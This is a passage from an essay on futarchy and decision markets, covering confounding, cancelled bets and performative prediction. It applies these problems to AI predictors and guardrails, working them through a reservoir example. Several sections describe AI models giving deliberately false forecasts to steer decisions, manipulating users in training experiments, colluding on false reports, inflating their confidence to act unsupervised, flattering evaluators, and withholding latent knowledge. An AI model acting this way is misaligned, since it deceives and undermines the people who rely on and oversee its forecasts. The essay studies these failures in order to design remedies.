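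In 100 typical weeks, they release 26 times, 18 of them before a storm. They hold 74 times, only 2 of them before a storm. The conditional flood risks are therefore

P(flood | release) = (18 × 0.30 + 8 × 0.02) / 26 ≈ 21.4%

P(flood | hold) = (2 × 0.60 + 72 × 0.02) / 74 ≈ 3.6%

Imposing a choice from outside would not change the weather, so the causal risks use the ordinary one-in-five chance of a storm:

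P(flood | do(release)) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 7.6%

P(flood | do(hold)) = 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 13.6%

Releasing water makes floods less likely, but it looks six times as dangerous as holding it back because the operators release water when a storm is coming. The storm is a confounder because it influences both the choice and the outcome.

Traders who knew the operators' habits but not their weather reports would correctly value the no-flood asset at about 79 cents in the release market and 96 cents in the hold market. A trader who paid 92 cents for the release asset because releasing water protects the town would lose about 13 cents on average when the bet wasn't called off. But an authority that took these prices as advice would keep the gates shut.

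But if the authority always followed the prices, the operators' habits would no longer determine when it released water, and a release would stop being a sign of a storm. People have disagreed for more than ten years about whether this solves the problem.

### Putting the market in charge

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which the winner of the US presidential election has no effect on whether North Korea attacks an American city. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and the attack happens in two of them. The election result happens to be correlated with whether rebels overthrow North Korea's leader, so the chance of an attack is 1 in 3 given that Hillary Clinton wins and 1 in 4 given that Jeb Bush wins. These probabilities differ even though every trader knows all of this.

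Anders_H thought the gap would disappear if the country committed to choosing its president by market prices alone. Hanson takes a similar view in *Decision Selection Bias*, which is also his name for the problem. He writes that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision maker uses information that the prices don't contain, and he thinks serious cases are rare. To construct a case in which prices would mislead a company about dismissing its chief executive, he had to assume that the board knew exactly what the stock would be worth either way, and then pick an especially unfavourable correlation between the two values.

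The blogger Dynomight argued in 2025 that putting the market in charge isn't enough, because traders also expect new information to reach the market before it closes. In one example, two coins each have a market. The organisers will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 if it lands heads, and cancel all bets on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads.

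Coin A is the slightly better choice, but a trader may pay more for coin B. If somebody discovers that coin B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it, and the trader will win. If it turns out always to land tails, its price will fall and the trader will get her money back. A trader who is sure that the truth will come out in time can therefore pay almost a dollar for coin B.

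Critics replied that the argument fails for the trader whose own bid pushes coin B into the lead, because she can't treat the high price as a sign that somebody else has examined the coin. If she still thinks coin A is better, she should sell. Dynomight accepted that the last bidder has a reason to be honest, but worried that traders would then wait until the final second.

Bolton Bailey turned the thought experiment into a real market, as Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. The truth about coin B was due to be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. Until then, traders priced coin B far above coin A, although everyone knew that coin A was more likely to land heads. By the close, the prices reflected the coins' true chances. Both sides could claim some support from this, since the early prices were badly wrong but the price that determined the decision was accurate.

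Dynomight then described a version in which the bias would last until the end. Each day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, they close the market immediately, and if it is 2, they reveal the truth about coin B. Either event is equally likely to happen first. While coin B leads, a bet on it stands if the market closes first, or if the truth comes out first and is favourable. A contract on coin B is therefore worth

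0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 74 cents

where the top line is the chance that the bet stands and wins, and the bottom line is the chance that it stands. The market could then choose coin B over a coin that landed heads 70 per cent of the time.

Hanson agrees that prices would be biased in both versions and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set a price but before somebody decides. If the closing date is uncertain, he proposes holding a new market just before each moment when a decision is possible, with waiting as a third option. The water authority could open a market every morning on whether to release, hold or wait until tomorrow.

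### What cancelled bets cannot reveal

Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't solve the problem within a single market. The proof allows the payout to be any function f(x, y, z) of the price x a trader pays, the final price y and the outcome z, except that the exchange must refund x if y is below some cut-off.

Suppose two traders both think the price has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the cut-off, and that the coin would then land heads 80 per cent of the time. If the price falls short, one thinks the chance of heads would be 40 per cent and the other thinks 10 per cent, so their overall estimates are 60 and 45 per cent. But they disagree only about cases in which they would get their money back, so every payout function gives them the same expected return, and none can make both of them bid their overall estimates.

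This result shows only that one market with cancelled bets can't always extract a trader's full estimate. Futarchy compares two markets and just has to rank the options correctly. The proof doesn't show that it will rank them wrongly, but the two-coin example shows that it can when news may arrive between the last trades and the decision.

### Can a market create its own confounder?

The essay *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further, arguing that traders' beliefs about a market can distort its prices even without any outside news. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. The bull would slightly reduce national welfare, but if traders believe that markets approve such monuments only when the economy is strong, they will take approval as a sign of a strong economy and bid up the price of welfare given approval.

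The essay divides the gap between the two prices into a signal and the policy's own effect. The signal is

(W_G − W_B) × [P(good times | approved) − P(good times | rejected)]

where W_G and W_B are welfare in good and bad times. Suppose that welfare is 0.5 higher in good times, and that good times have a probability of 70 per cent given approval and 30 per cent given rejection. The signal is then worth 0.2. A bull that reduced welfare by 0.05 would still win by 0.15. By the same reasoning, a market might reject a useful bailout because approving one would suggest that a crisis was near.

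The evidence for this is thin. In the 2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features, with bets that counted only if the company tested the feature. Traders were too optimistic about features with low and middling market prices. The essay suggests that they assumed any feature worth testing must have some merit, but accepts that this evidence is circumstantial. Ford's managers chose what to test, so the case also provides little evidence about markets whose prices determine the decision.

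The essay's model also assumes that approval correlates with good times, without deriving this from how people trade. If approval depends only on the closing price, a trader who can see that price in the final minutes learns almost nothing new from approval. She can learn something from it only if she expects other people's knowledge to affect the price after she has bought.

That makes the length of the measuring period important. A designer can't fully protect against both brief price swings and news that arrives between a trade and the decision. Hanson's two-week test for national laws stops a brief swing from deciding the matter but leaves plenty of time for such news. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends a short period that everyone knows about in advance, with extra rewards for information just before it begins.

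### What the remedies cost

An authority that commits to deciding immediately based on the market price gives up the freedom to use later information. If a new weather report arrives on Saturday, after Friday's market has closed, the authority must either ignore it or open another market. Anders_H adds that such a commitment allows only one measure of success per decision, since two measures could favor different choices. But that measure can combine many things.

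The authority could instead publish what its operators know. Traders who had seen the weather report would put the flood risk in a storm week at 30 per cent if the authority releases water and 60 per cent if it holds the water back, correctly ranking the two options. In a calm week they would see that the choice doesn't affect flooding, so the authority could save its water for the summer. This works only for knowledge that the operators can put into words and are allowed to share. Hanson would also let people with inside knowledge trade. Prices would then reflect hunches that nobody would write in a report, but the people who run the gates would have a financial interest in the outcome.

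If nobody knows yet whether a storm is coming, the authority could open separate markets for storm weeks and calm weeks, then weight the prices by the chance of each. Anders_H considers this impractical. Ten yes-or-no confounders have 1,024 combinations, so two options would need 2,048 markets, and the exchange would cancel nearly all the bets. Traders could also disagree about which confounders to include.

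Scott Alexander suggests a less demanding method in *Mantic Monday* (January 2026). Traders would bet today on what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the decision. If everyone will know by then whether a storm is coming, the release market will imply a flood risk of 30 per cent with probability 0.2 and 2 per cent with probability 0.8. The average is 7.6 per cent, exactly the causal risk, and the same calculation gives 13.6 per cent for holding. Alexander accepts that the method fails if the decision depends on something traders still don't know on the eve. In the reservoir example, a forecast from a private weather service that influenced the decision would be enough to make it fail.

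The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random, because the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on the weather. But whether this corrects the ranking can depend on which bets count. Suppose the operators toss a coin in 5 per cent of weeks and follow their usual habits in the rest. If bets count in every week, the conditional flood risks become 20.1 per cent for releasing and 3.9 per cent for holding, and the ranking is still wrong. If bets count only in the coin-toss weeks, traders should arrive at 7.6 per cent for releasing and 13.6 per cent for holding, which is the correct ranking.

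In coin-toss weeks, the average flood risk would be 10.6 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent if the authority always released water. With one coin-toss week in twenty, this would raise the overall risk by only 0.15 percentage points, but the authority would still find the policy hard to explain to a town that had flooded after a coin toss.

Choosing at random less often is safer but gives traders less reason to take part. *no futarchy doesn't have this edt flaw*, a reply to Dynomight, proposes cancelling the market 99.9 per cent of the time and choosing at random in the remaining 0.1 per cent. Someone who would normally offer $10,000 to attract traders might then have to offer $10 million, because traders would almost never collect it. According to the reply, an insurer could cover this for about $10,010. Commenters objected that tying up millions of dollars costs money even for a day, though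 one pointed out that the same money could back 1,000 markets if only one would count. Cancelling nearly every bet also makes it cheaper for a contractor to push up the market price of its own bid.

Hanson's version avoids trying out policies that look bad. He suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise adopt. This should give good estimates of what happens without a change, although a reader of the post pointed out that bets on rejection would probably have to count only when the rejection was random. Estimates of what happens with the change could still be biased.

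The authority can also randomise only the decisions it controls. It can toss a coin to decide whether to open its own gates, but not whether farmers upstream open theirs.

### The same mistake in an AI predictor

Replacing the traders with an AI model does not remove the confounder. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 weeks of records that list releases and floods but not storms. The records contain about 56 floods after 260 releases and 26 floods after 740 weeks of holding. The model will learn to predict a flood risk of 21.4 per cent after a release and 3.6 per cent after holding, and a proper scoring rule will reward those forecasts. As long as the operators keep their habits, floods will occur as often as the model predicts, so a good track record would not expose the problem.

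An AI model has an advantage over a market when the records include the weather, because it can separate storm weeks from calm ones and calculate the causal risks without anyone opening 2,048 markets. It can do this only for confounders that somebody recorded or that it can infer from other data.

#### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to distinguish between observing something and imposing it. They want developers to train it on statements written with Pearl's do-operator, which could be generated, for example, from small pieces of possible causal models. An imposed action can change the predictor's beliefs about the future but should not change its beliefs about the past. A water authority could test this by asking how likely it is that the operators received a storm warning on Thursday. The probability should rise if the predictor is told that they released water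 on Friday, but stay the same if it is told that somebody forced a release on Friday.

As written, however, the requirement covers only one kind of action, the release of the predictor's own answers. Bengio and colleagues included it because a published forecast can change the world. A guardrail for a dam needs the same requirement for opening a gate, and the code around the predictor must send it the causal question. An honest answer to the conditional question, "how likely is a flood, given that we release water?", could be 21.4 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that questions with the do-operator don't yet fit their formal language, and leave a fully rigorous version for later.

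Bengio and colleagues' predictor weighs causal models that sometimes fit the data equally well. They give the example of an object's mass in kilograms and in pounds, where either number could be described as the cause of the other. That ambiguity is harmless, unlike the one at the reservoir. If the records leave out storms, a model in which releases cause floods fits them as well as one in which storms cause both the releases and the floods.

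Suppose the predictor gives probability w to the model in which releases cause floods, and the rest to the storm model. Its causal forecasts are then roughly

release: 7.6% + 13.8% × w

hold: 13.6% − 10.0% × w

Holding looks safer once w is above about 0.25. The predictor could give the correct explanation a probability of 70 per cent and still favour the wrong choice. The safety case does not cover this kind of honest mistake. But the explanations returned with the predictor's answer might show the engineers that the choice depends on whether storms explain the releases, and they could then look up old weather reports.

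Bengio and colleagues also assume that every future event follows a causal mechanism that was at work in the past. This is reasonable for water flowing through a gate, since the laws of physics don't change. It is harder to apply to a policy that nobody has tried. If people build houses on the floodplain because they trust the new gate policy, the psychology behind this may be old, but the predictor needs data from a comparable case. The assumption guarantees only that a relevant mechanism exists, and the records may contain little evidence of it.

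#### The Open Agency Architecture

The verifier in davidad's design already checks the right thing, which is do(π), the result of imposing a policy. Its accuracy depends on the causes that people and AI systems have written into the world model. If they calculate the effect of a release from the gates' discharge rate and the shape of the river, the operators' habits don't matter. If they estimate it from the flood records, they could write the 21.4 per cent into the model as a causal effect, and the verifier's proof would then be valid even though the plan was wrong.

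A readable model makes this mistake easier to catch. A hydrologist who reads in it that releases cause floods, with no mention of storms, will object immediately. The engineers could also keep both explanations in the set of models and require a plan to be safe under each, although this might leave no acceptable plan. The risk is greater for the parts of a model that describe people, because modellers have no equivalent of the discharge rate to calculate from and would often have to rely on records of what people did when they were free to choose.

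#### Approval-based planners

An approval-based planner relies on the evaluator's beliefs about cause and effect. The chief engineer knows why her operators release water and would never blame the releases for the storms, but a learned copy of her judgement might. Suppose developers train the copy on ratings she gave at the end of each week, when she knew whether the town had flooded. Weeks with releases would have worse ratings on average, so a copy that didn't see the weather could learn that she disapproves of releasing water.

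Ratings given before the action avoid this error, because the engineer has to work out what the release would do. The copy could still confuse two features that usually went together in the plans she rated, such as a large release and poor preparation. Because it learns her scores but not her reasons, nobody can find the confusion by reading it, as they could with a written world model. Developers would have to give the copy pairs of plans that differ in only one respect and compare its scores with hers.

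### Testing language models on interventions

Large language models learn mostly from what people wrote about events and their causes. There is good evidence that they can forecast some outcomes. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes using a model's predictions to reduce the noise in trials. The predictions were informative. In one case study, the model used text and its general knowledge to predict which scientific papers would receive more citations. In others, it had only tables of numbers.

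This doesn't show that the models can predict what a treatment does. The trials assigned treatments at random, and the researchers used a method that keeps the estimated effect unbiased however poor the predictions are. A model could predict citations well from an author's reputation without being able to predict whether a given intervention would increase them.

A more ambitious idea is to let a language model stand in for the people in an experiment. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) sets out a framework for this. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect

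τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) the same person's outcome without it. Researchers can randomly decide which version of a prompt the model receives, much as a company randomly decides which version of a web page a customer sees. But this removes only the confounding in who gets which version. A model told that "the operators released water on Friday" may infer that a storm was coming, however the researchers chose that prompt, and its answer would then include the storm.

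It is also not enough for a model's answers to resemble real data, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) points out in its title. In the reservoir example, a model that perfectly reproduced the recorded flood rates of 21.4 per cent after releases and 3.6 per cent after holding would still recommend the wrong action.

A fair test would score a model's predictions of how the outcomes of two actions differ, using randomised trials whose results the model could not have seen in training. Many such trials exist for medicines and web pages but almost none for dams, so a water authority would have to test its predictor on a simulated river, where engineers can run the same storm twice and change only the gate settings.

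## Getting honest forecasts when forecasts affect the result

A predictor with perfect knowledge may still give a false forecast if it earns a better score. Proper scoring rules ensure that honesty earns the best expected score only when the forecast doesn't affect what happens next. In these systems, it can do so in two ways. Decision-makers use forecasts to choose an option, so a predictor can influence which of its forecasts get tested. A public forecast can also change the event it describes.

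### When the worse option is easier to predict

Suppose one of the reservoir's gates has jammed. A diver would free it with probability 0.6, and running the motor in reverse would free it with probability 0.1 (these figures are again invented). The authority asks an AI model for both probabilities, tries the option with the higher one, and penalises the model by the squared error of its forecast for that option. Nobody finds out whether the other option would have worked.

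If an option works with probability p and the model reports r, the model's expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

An honest forecast makes the second term zero. The first remains because even a perfect forecaster can't know how an uncertain event will turn out, and it is largest when p is one half. If the model is honest, the authority sends the diver, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the model reports 0.05 for the diver instead, the authority tries the motor, and the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false forecast is never scored because the diver is never sent. The model therefore scores best by steering the authority towards an attempt with a 90% chance of failing.

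Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can reward honesty about every option if the forecasts fully determine the choice. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a short proof for markets. If two forecasters agree about the diver but disagree about the motor, and the authority is certain to send the diver, any given report earns both of them the same expected score. No scoring rule can therefore give each of them an incentive to report their own belief about the motor.

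A trader can exploit this too. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in either solar or wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company builds wind and she earns nothing, because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company builds solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and she expects to gain 2/9 of a point for her correction.

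An authority could ask only that the forecaster get the best option chosen and be honest about that one. Othman and Sandholm found rules that achieve this when there are just two outcomes, "good" and "bad". If the forecaster reports a probability r that the chosen option will work, one such rule pays 2r − r² if it works and −r² if it fails. An honest forecaster who believes the probability is p expects p², which is 0.36 with the diver and 0.01 with the motor, and so prefers the diver. Chen and colleagues extend the idea to a single expert who recommends an action and receives, for example, a share of the company's profit.

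The drawback is that the designer has to build the objective into the predictor's score, which gives the predictor a stake in success and undoes the separation between values and forecasts. A predictor that scores higher when the gate opens also scores higher when the authority wrongly believes that it opened, much like the planner that adjusted the bridge gauge.

### Giving every option a chance

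The authority can restore honesty about both options by sometimes trying the one that looks worse, and dividing each penalty by the probability with which it chose that option. Suppose it tries the favourite 99 times in 100. The model's expected loss is then

0.99 × (favourite's loss / 0.99) + 0.01 × (other option's loss / 0.01)

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the two losses. Honest forecasts give 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, while reporting 0.05 for the diver gives 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63. The authority would still try the motor almost every time, but when it did occasionally send the diver, the model's large error would be multiplied by 100.

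Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will study everything equally if any question might be marked and questions count for proportionally more the less often they are marked. Chen and colleagues also prove that a decision market can't reward honesty about every option unless each has some chance of being chosen. That chance can be tiny, and trying the motor once in 100 times lowers the average chance of freeing the gate only from 60 to 59.5 per cent.

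Traders could take part in such a scheme by buying ordinary assets. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show that each winning asset should pay $1 divided by the probability of the chosen action. If the authority had a 1% chance of trying the motor, an asset on the motor would therefore pay $100 if the authority tried it and it worked. Traders don't get their money back when the authority does something else, as they would on Hanson's exchange.

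But the authority must actually be willing to take every option, including one that might drown somebody. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that people often can't commit to this, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. An AI model also needs more training data when the probabilities are smaller. At a probability of 1 in 100, the model would rarely encounter the penalty for lying about the diver.

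Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used a simulation with two urns to test how easily simple learning agents would discover the lie. Each urn was either good, with two-thirds red balls, or bad, with one-third. The agents drew a ball, reported how likely each urn was to be good, and earned a score for the urn that the decision maker then picked. When the decision maker always picked the urn reported as more likely to be good, most single agents still learned to report honestly, although lying would have earned a higher score. Some learned to understate the other urn's chance of being good after drawing a red ball. When three agents reported in turn, the first exaggerated and took most of the reward, but the other two corrected the exaggeration, so the final forecasts were accurate.

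Wang and Pfeiffer explain that a small lie brings no benefit if it doesn't change the choice, so agents that learn by small adjustments tend to miss the larger lie that would benefit them. This is only mildly reassuring, because a more capable model could find that lie by reasoning about how the authority decides.

### Making predictors compete

Hudson proposes a way to remove the incentive without ever deliberately choosing a bad option. Two or more predictors forecast every option, and each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the others' average accuracy. The authority takes the most favourable forecast for each option, then picks the option with the best of these forecasts.

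Suppose predictors A and B both report 0.1 for the motor. Only their forecasts for the diver vary:

| A's forecast for the diver | B's forecast for the diver | What the authority tries | A's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Diver | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | Diver | −0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Motor | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | Diver | +0.30 |

A no longer gains by steering the authority towards the motor, because an easier prediction helps B just as much. If both understate the diver's chances, either can gain 0.30 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its report, the authority picks its best option and all the forecasts for that option are honest. This holds for any number of possible outcomes, and nobody has to tell the predictors which outcomes are good.

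Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and predictors alike, only this zero-sum kind can work, so a developer is unlikely to arrive at these incentives by accident. Ordinary contests don't provide them either. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* recounts a finding by Witkowski and colleagues that a single prize for the winner leads forecasters to exaggerate.

Forecasts for rejected options are less reliable. Both predictors could report 0.3 for the motor without losing anything, as long as the authority still sent the diver. To get honest forecasts for several options, the authority can choose among them at random, and it can leave out any it would never accept.

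Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user favoured actions with better predicted outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the user's choice. With ordinary scoring, a model became very accurate about whichever action the user took, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept rising.

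A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the user. Training the model through zero-sum competition between two of its slightly different predictions removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training that ignored how the predictions influenced the user.

The proof assumes that every predictor has the true probabilities. The experiments relaxed this assumption only slightly, by switching off random parts of one network so that its two predictions differed. Another weakness is that competition removes the reward for manipulation but doesn't penalise predictors that manipulate together. In the third row of the table, both predictors understate the diver's chances and each scores zero, just as if both had been honest. Two copies of a model that favoured the motor for reasons unrelated to the score would therefore lose nothing by giving the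 same false forecast.

### Who writes the answer key

All these scoring rules assume that someone other than the adviser finds out whether the gate opened. In practice, the authority might have the same AI model recommend the diver and later write the incident report. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes settlement factorization, a rule under which an adviser's report may influence the decision but not the verdict that determines the adviser's own pay. The verdict could come from a sensor on the gate, an inspector, or other advisers' reports.

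Few evaluators are completely independent. Della Penna therefore measures leakage, ε, which is the most that an adviser's report can change the probability of any verdict on it. Honest advice remains the best choice if

γ > D + 2Lε

where γ is how much more honesty earns than lying would under a perfect evaluator, D is the adviser's own interest in the decision, and L is how much the payment can vary with the verdict. Half of the 2Lε comes from manipulating the verdict, and half from telling a biased evaluator what it favours.

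Suppose honesty earns an extra $100, the payment can vary by L = $1,000, and leakage ε is 3 per cent. Then 2Lε is $60, so the adviser stays honest unless it has more than $40 to gain from the decision itself. Multiplying all payments by ten would raise that limit to $400. But if leakage were 6 per cent, 2Lε would be $120, and increasing all payments wouldn't help because 2Lε would grow in proportion to the reward for honesty. The authority would have to reduce the leakage, for example by settling a random share of cases with an audit that the adviser can't influence.

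An AI agent can have an interest in the decision without receiving any money. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) deals with agents that may act alone only if they report enough confidence. If the threshold is 90 per cent and the agent's true confidence is 85 per cent, reporting 90 adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to its expected squared error. A small reward for finishing the job unsupervised therefore outweighs the penalty, even though somebody checks the result every time.

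Della Penna's rule preserves an incentive for honesty, but another scheme, such as Hudson's, has to create that incentive first. Della Penna doesn't claim that the rule solves collusion or fixes a bad evaluator.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose the authority publishes a forecast of the chance of a water shortage this summer. If the figure is below 30 per cent, residents carry on as usual and the true chance is 5 per cent. If it is 30 per cent or more, they rush to fill their tanks and ponds, which raises the true chance to 90 per cent. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 90 per cent would therefore both be accurate.

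This is performative prediction, in which publishing a forecast changes the probability of what it forecasts. If f(r) is the probability of a shortage after the authority publishes r, a forecast is a fixed point when

f(r) = r

At a fixed point, the forecast is still correct after everybody has read it. In this example only 5 and 90 per cent qualify.

A predictor that minimises expected squared error would publish 5 per cent, with an expected loss of 0.0475, rather than 90 per cent, with an expected loss of 0.09. But it would choose the safer forecast only by luck. In a drier year, the two fixed points might be 20 and 99 per cent, with expected losses of 0.16 and 0.0099. The same predictor would then publish 99 per cent and cause the shortage, because a near-certain shortage is easier to predict than a moderate risk of one.

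It might not even choose a fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI model forecasts a bank run. The true probability after publication is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all come true. But the lowest expected squared error, 0.054, comes from forecasting a run with certainty. The true probability would then be 94.6 per cent, so the forecast would be wrong as well as harmful. Honestly forecasting 10 per cent would give a loss of 0.09.

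Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after it has influenced the outcome. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to a fixed point, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. They prove that their method can't do this for questions with three or more outcomes.

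According to Oesterheld and colleagues, prediction markets do better here because they lead to fixed points or come close. If the price implied that a bank run was certain, a trader who put the chance at 94.6 per cent would sell. Repeatedly retraining a model on the results of its last forecasts also leads to a fixed point if the forecasts stop changing, as long as each round treats those results as given. In the bank example, forecasts that start below 60 per cent would gradually fall to 10, and those that start above 60 would rise to 90.

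Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because people's response to it changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of a large wave of cases is above 50 per cent. The wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Any forecast above 50 per cent therefore makes the true chance zero, and any other forecast makes it 100 per cent.

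They propose publishing a forecast for each possible response, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts are correct whatever the policymakers do. The water authority could similarly publish a 5 per cent risk of a shortage if residents leave their tanks alone and a 90 per cent risk if they fill them. This works if the forecast affects the shortage only through whether residents fill their tanks, and nothing else influences both that decision and the shortage. But if the authority uses such forecasts to choose an action, the predictor can again gain by steering that choice.

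Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can fail even when a correct forecast exists. One of their solutions is to score a forecast by an estimate of its squared distance from the true probability, which leaves out p(1 − p), the expected loss that remains even when the forecast is correct. If the same forecast produces two independent outcomes x₁ and x₂, the product (r − x₁)(r − x₂) has an expected value of (r − f(r))². Every fixed point then has an expected loss of zero, so the predictor no longer gains by causing a shortage. This method suits forecasts that go to many similar places at once, because a single town has only one summer a year and so can't supply two outcomes for the same forecast.

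### Who chooses between fixed points

Scientist AI handles the problem outside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues treat the published answer as an action. For each figure r that the authority might publish, the scaffold can ask the predictor for

Q(shortage | do(publish r))

and look for a figure that equals the answer. The predictor only has to say what would follow from each publication. If several figures pass, the scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. If none passes, it can publish the one with the smallest gap.

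That last step could mislead people. Suppose the risk is 40 per cent without water rationing and 5 per cent with it, and the council rations whenever the forecast is 30 per cent or more. No published forecast would then match the actual risk. The gap between the two is smallest when the forecast is just below 30 per cent, so the scaffold would publish about 29.9 per cent, the council would not ration, and the actual risk would be 40 per cent. Publishing the risks both with and without rationing would be far more useful.

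When several figures pass, people can't choose between them by accuracy, because each would be correct once published. Choosing the one with the smallest expected error would mean choosing the panic in the dry year. People have to decide which future they want. This is easy in the water example, but harder for a regulator who must publish either 10 or 90 per cent for a badly run bank, because the low figure protects people who leave their money there but also keeps the bank in business.

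The rule for choosing between forecasts is therefore part of the objective, so the people who set the harm limits should write it too. Bengio and colleagues suggest choosing the safer forecast, but someone still has to decide whom it should be safer for. In futarchy, by contrast, traders' expectations determine which forecast the market settles on, and nobody votes on that choice.

### What takes the place of profit

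In futarchy, the hope of profit is supposed to keep forecasts honest. Each AI design needs something else to do that job.

Scientist AI relies on consequence-invariant training, which never rewards the predictor for influencing what the engineers try. Hudson's second experiment gives this approach some support, since training that ignored the forecasts' influence reduced manipulation. But Hudson warns that a model trained only on the past might behave differently once it can affect the future, especially if it searches for the forecast with the best expected score. Bengio and colleagues rely on their safety bound to keep that from causing serious harm.

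Hudson's approach is hard to combine fully with consequence-invariant training, because his predictors learn from what happened after the authority acted on their forecasts, and consequence-invariant training excludes that information. A developer must either remove those consequences from training or keep them and cancel the reward for influencing them.

In the Open Agency Architecture, the checker makes it unnecessary to trust the author of the proofs, but the numbers in the world model still have to be honest estimates. If an AI system writes that a gate jams once in 10,000 uses, no checker can detect whether that is the system's real estimate. Rewarding AI systems for every plan that passes would encourage them to write optimistic figures. The systems that build the model should therefore get no reward when a plan succeeds, and Hudson's scoring could make them compete to estimate the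 figures that somebody later measures.

An approval-based planner has the weakest protection. Even an honest prediction of the engineer's rating repeats her mistakes about the river, and a planner that describes its own plans can earn higher ratings by flattering her. Bengio and colleagues point to existing language models that validate vulnerable users' dangerous beliefs and plans. In Della Penna's terms, the planner's own words leak into the verdict. A designer could reduce this leakage by having a separate system describe each plan from the gate settings alone.

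### What a model knows but doesn't report

Rewarding right answers works only if they score higher than wrong ones. Suppose someone has adjusted the bridge gauge to read too low, but an AI model can infer the river's true level from rainfall and photographs. When the engineers ask how high the river is, the model could report the true level or the level they would believe from the gauge. Those two answers were the same in every training example where the gauge worked, so training could produce a model that infers the true level but reports what the engineers would believe.

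Christiano and others named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. It is a serious objection to any design that depends on an honest predictor, because a guardrail fails if the model detects a danger but omits it from its forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues claim to have a partial answer to this problem. Their predictor describes observed facts and hidden causes in the same language, so the engineers can ask whether "the gauge reads too low" is true, instead of asking what an inspector would say. The causes that the explainer proposes also feed into the forecast, so an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion would contain inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises.

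This should catch a false explanation more easily than an incomplete one. If the explanation leaves out the gauge, the remaining probabilities can be consistent with each other and still understate the flood risk. Bengio and colleagues accept that the problem is "not fully resolved", because a network may hold beliefs that it can't express in words. A hidden goal-seeking process inside the network could also give coherent explanations while distorting the forecasts that matter for safety. They say their safety bound is meant to cover such a process too, so they don't need a full solution.

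Betting markets avoid part of this difficulty. A hydrologist who suspects that the gauge is wrong can sell without explaining why, although she will profit only if the settlement eventually reflects the true level. Christiano's assistants can help an evaluator only with what they can explain. In davidad's design, an AI system that knew of a crack in the dam could submit a valid proof based on a world model that omits the crack. Other AI systems search that model for mistakes, but they also need an incentive to report what they find.

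## Checking the predictor: track record, independence and settlement

A predictor can be wrong even when it has every reason to be honest. A betting market reduces such errors by combining many forecasters, whose separate errors partly cancel out, and by taking money from those who were wrong, so they have less influence on later prices. A water authority that replaces the market with one AI model loses both protections and has to find out for itself how far to trust the forecasts.

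Adding independent judges can make a majority vote much more accurate. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) starts from a result on this that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each hydrologist has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better of two plans, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among three picks correctly 65 per cent of the time. With eleven hydrologists the figure is 75 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. If all eleven rely on the same faulty snow survey, their vote may be no more accurate than one hydrologist's judgment.

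### Testing a track record

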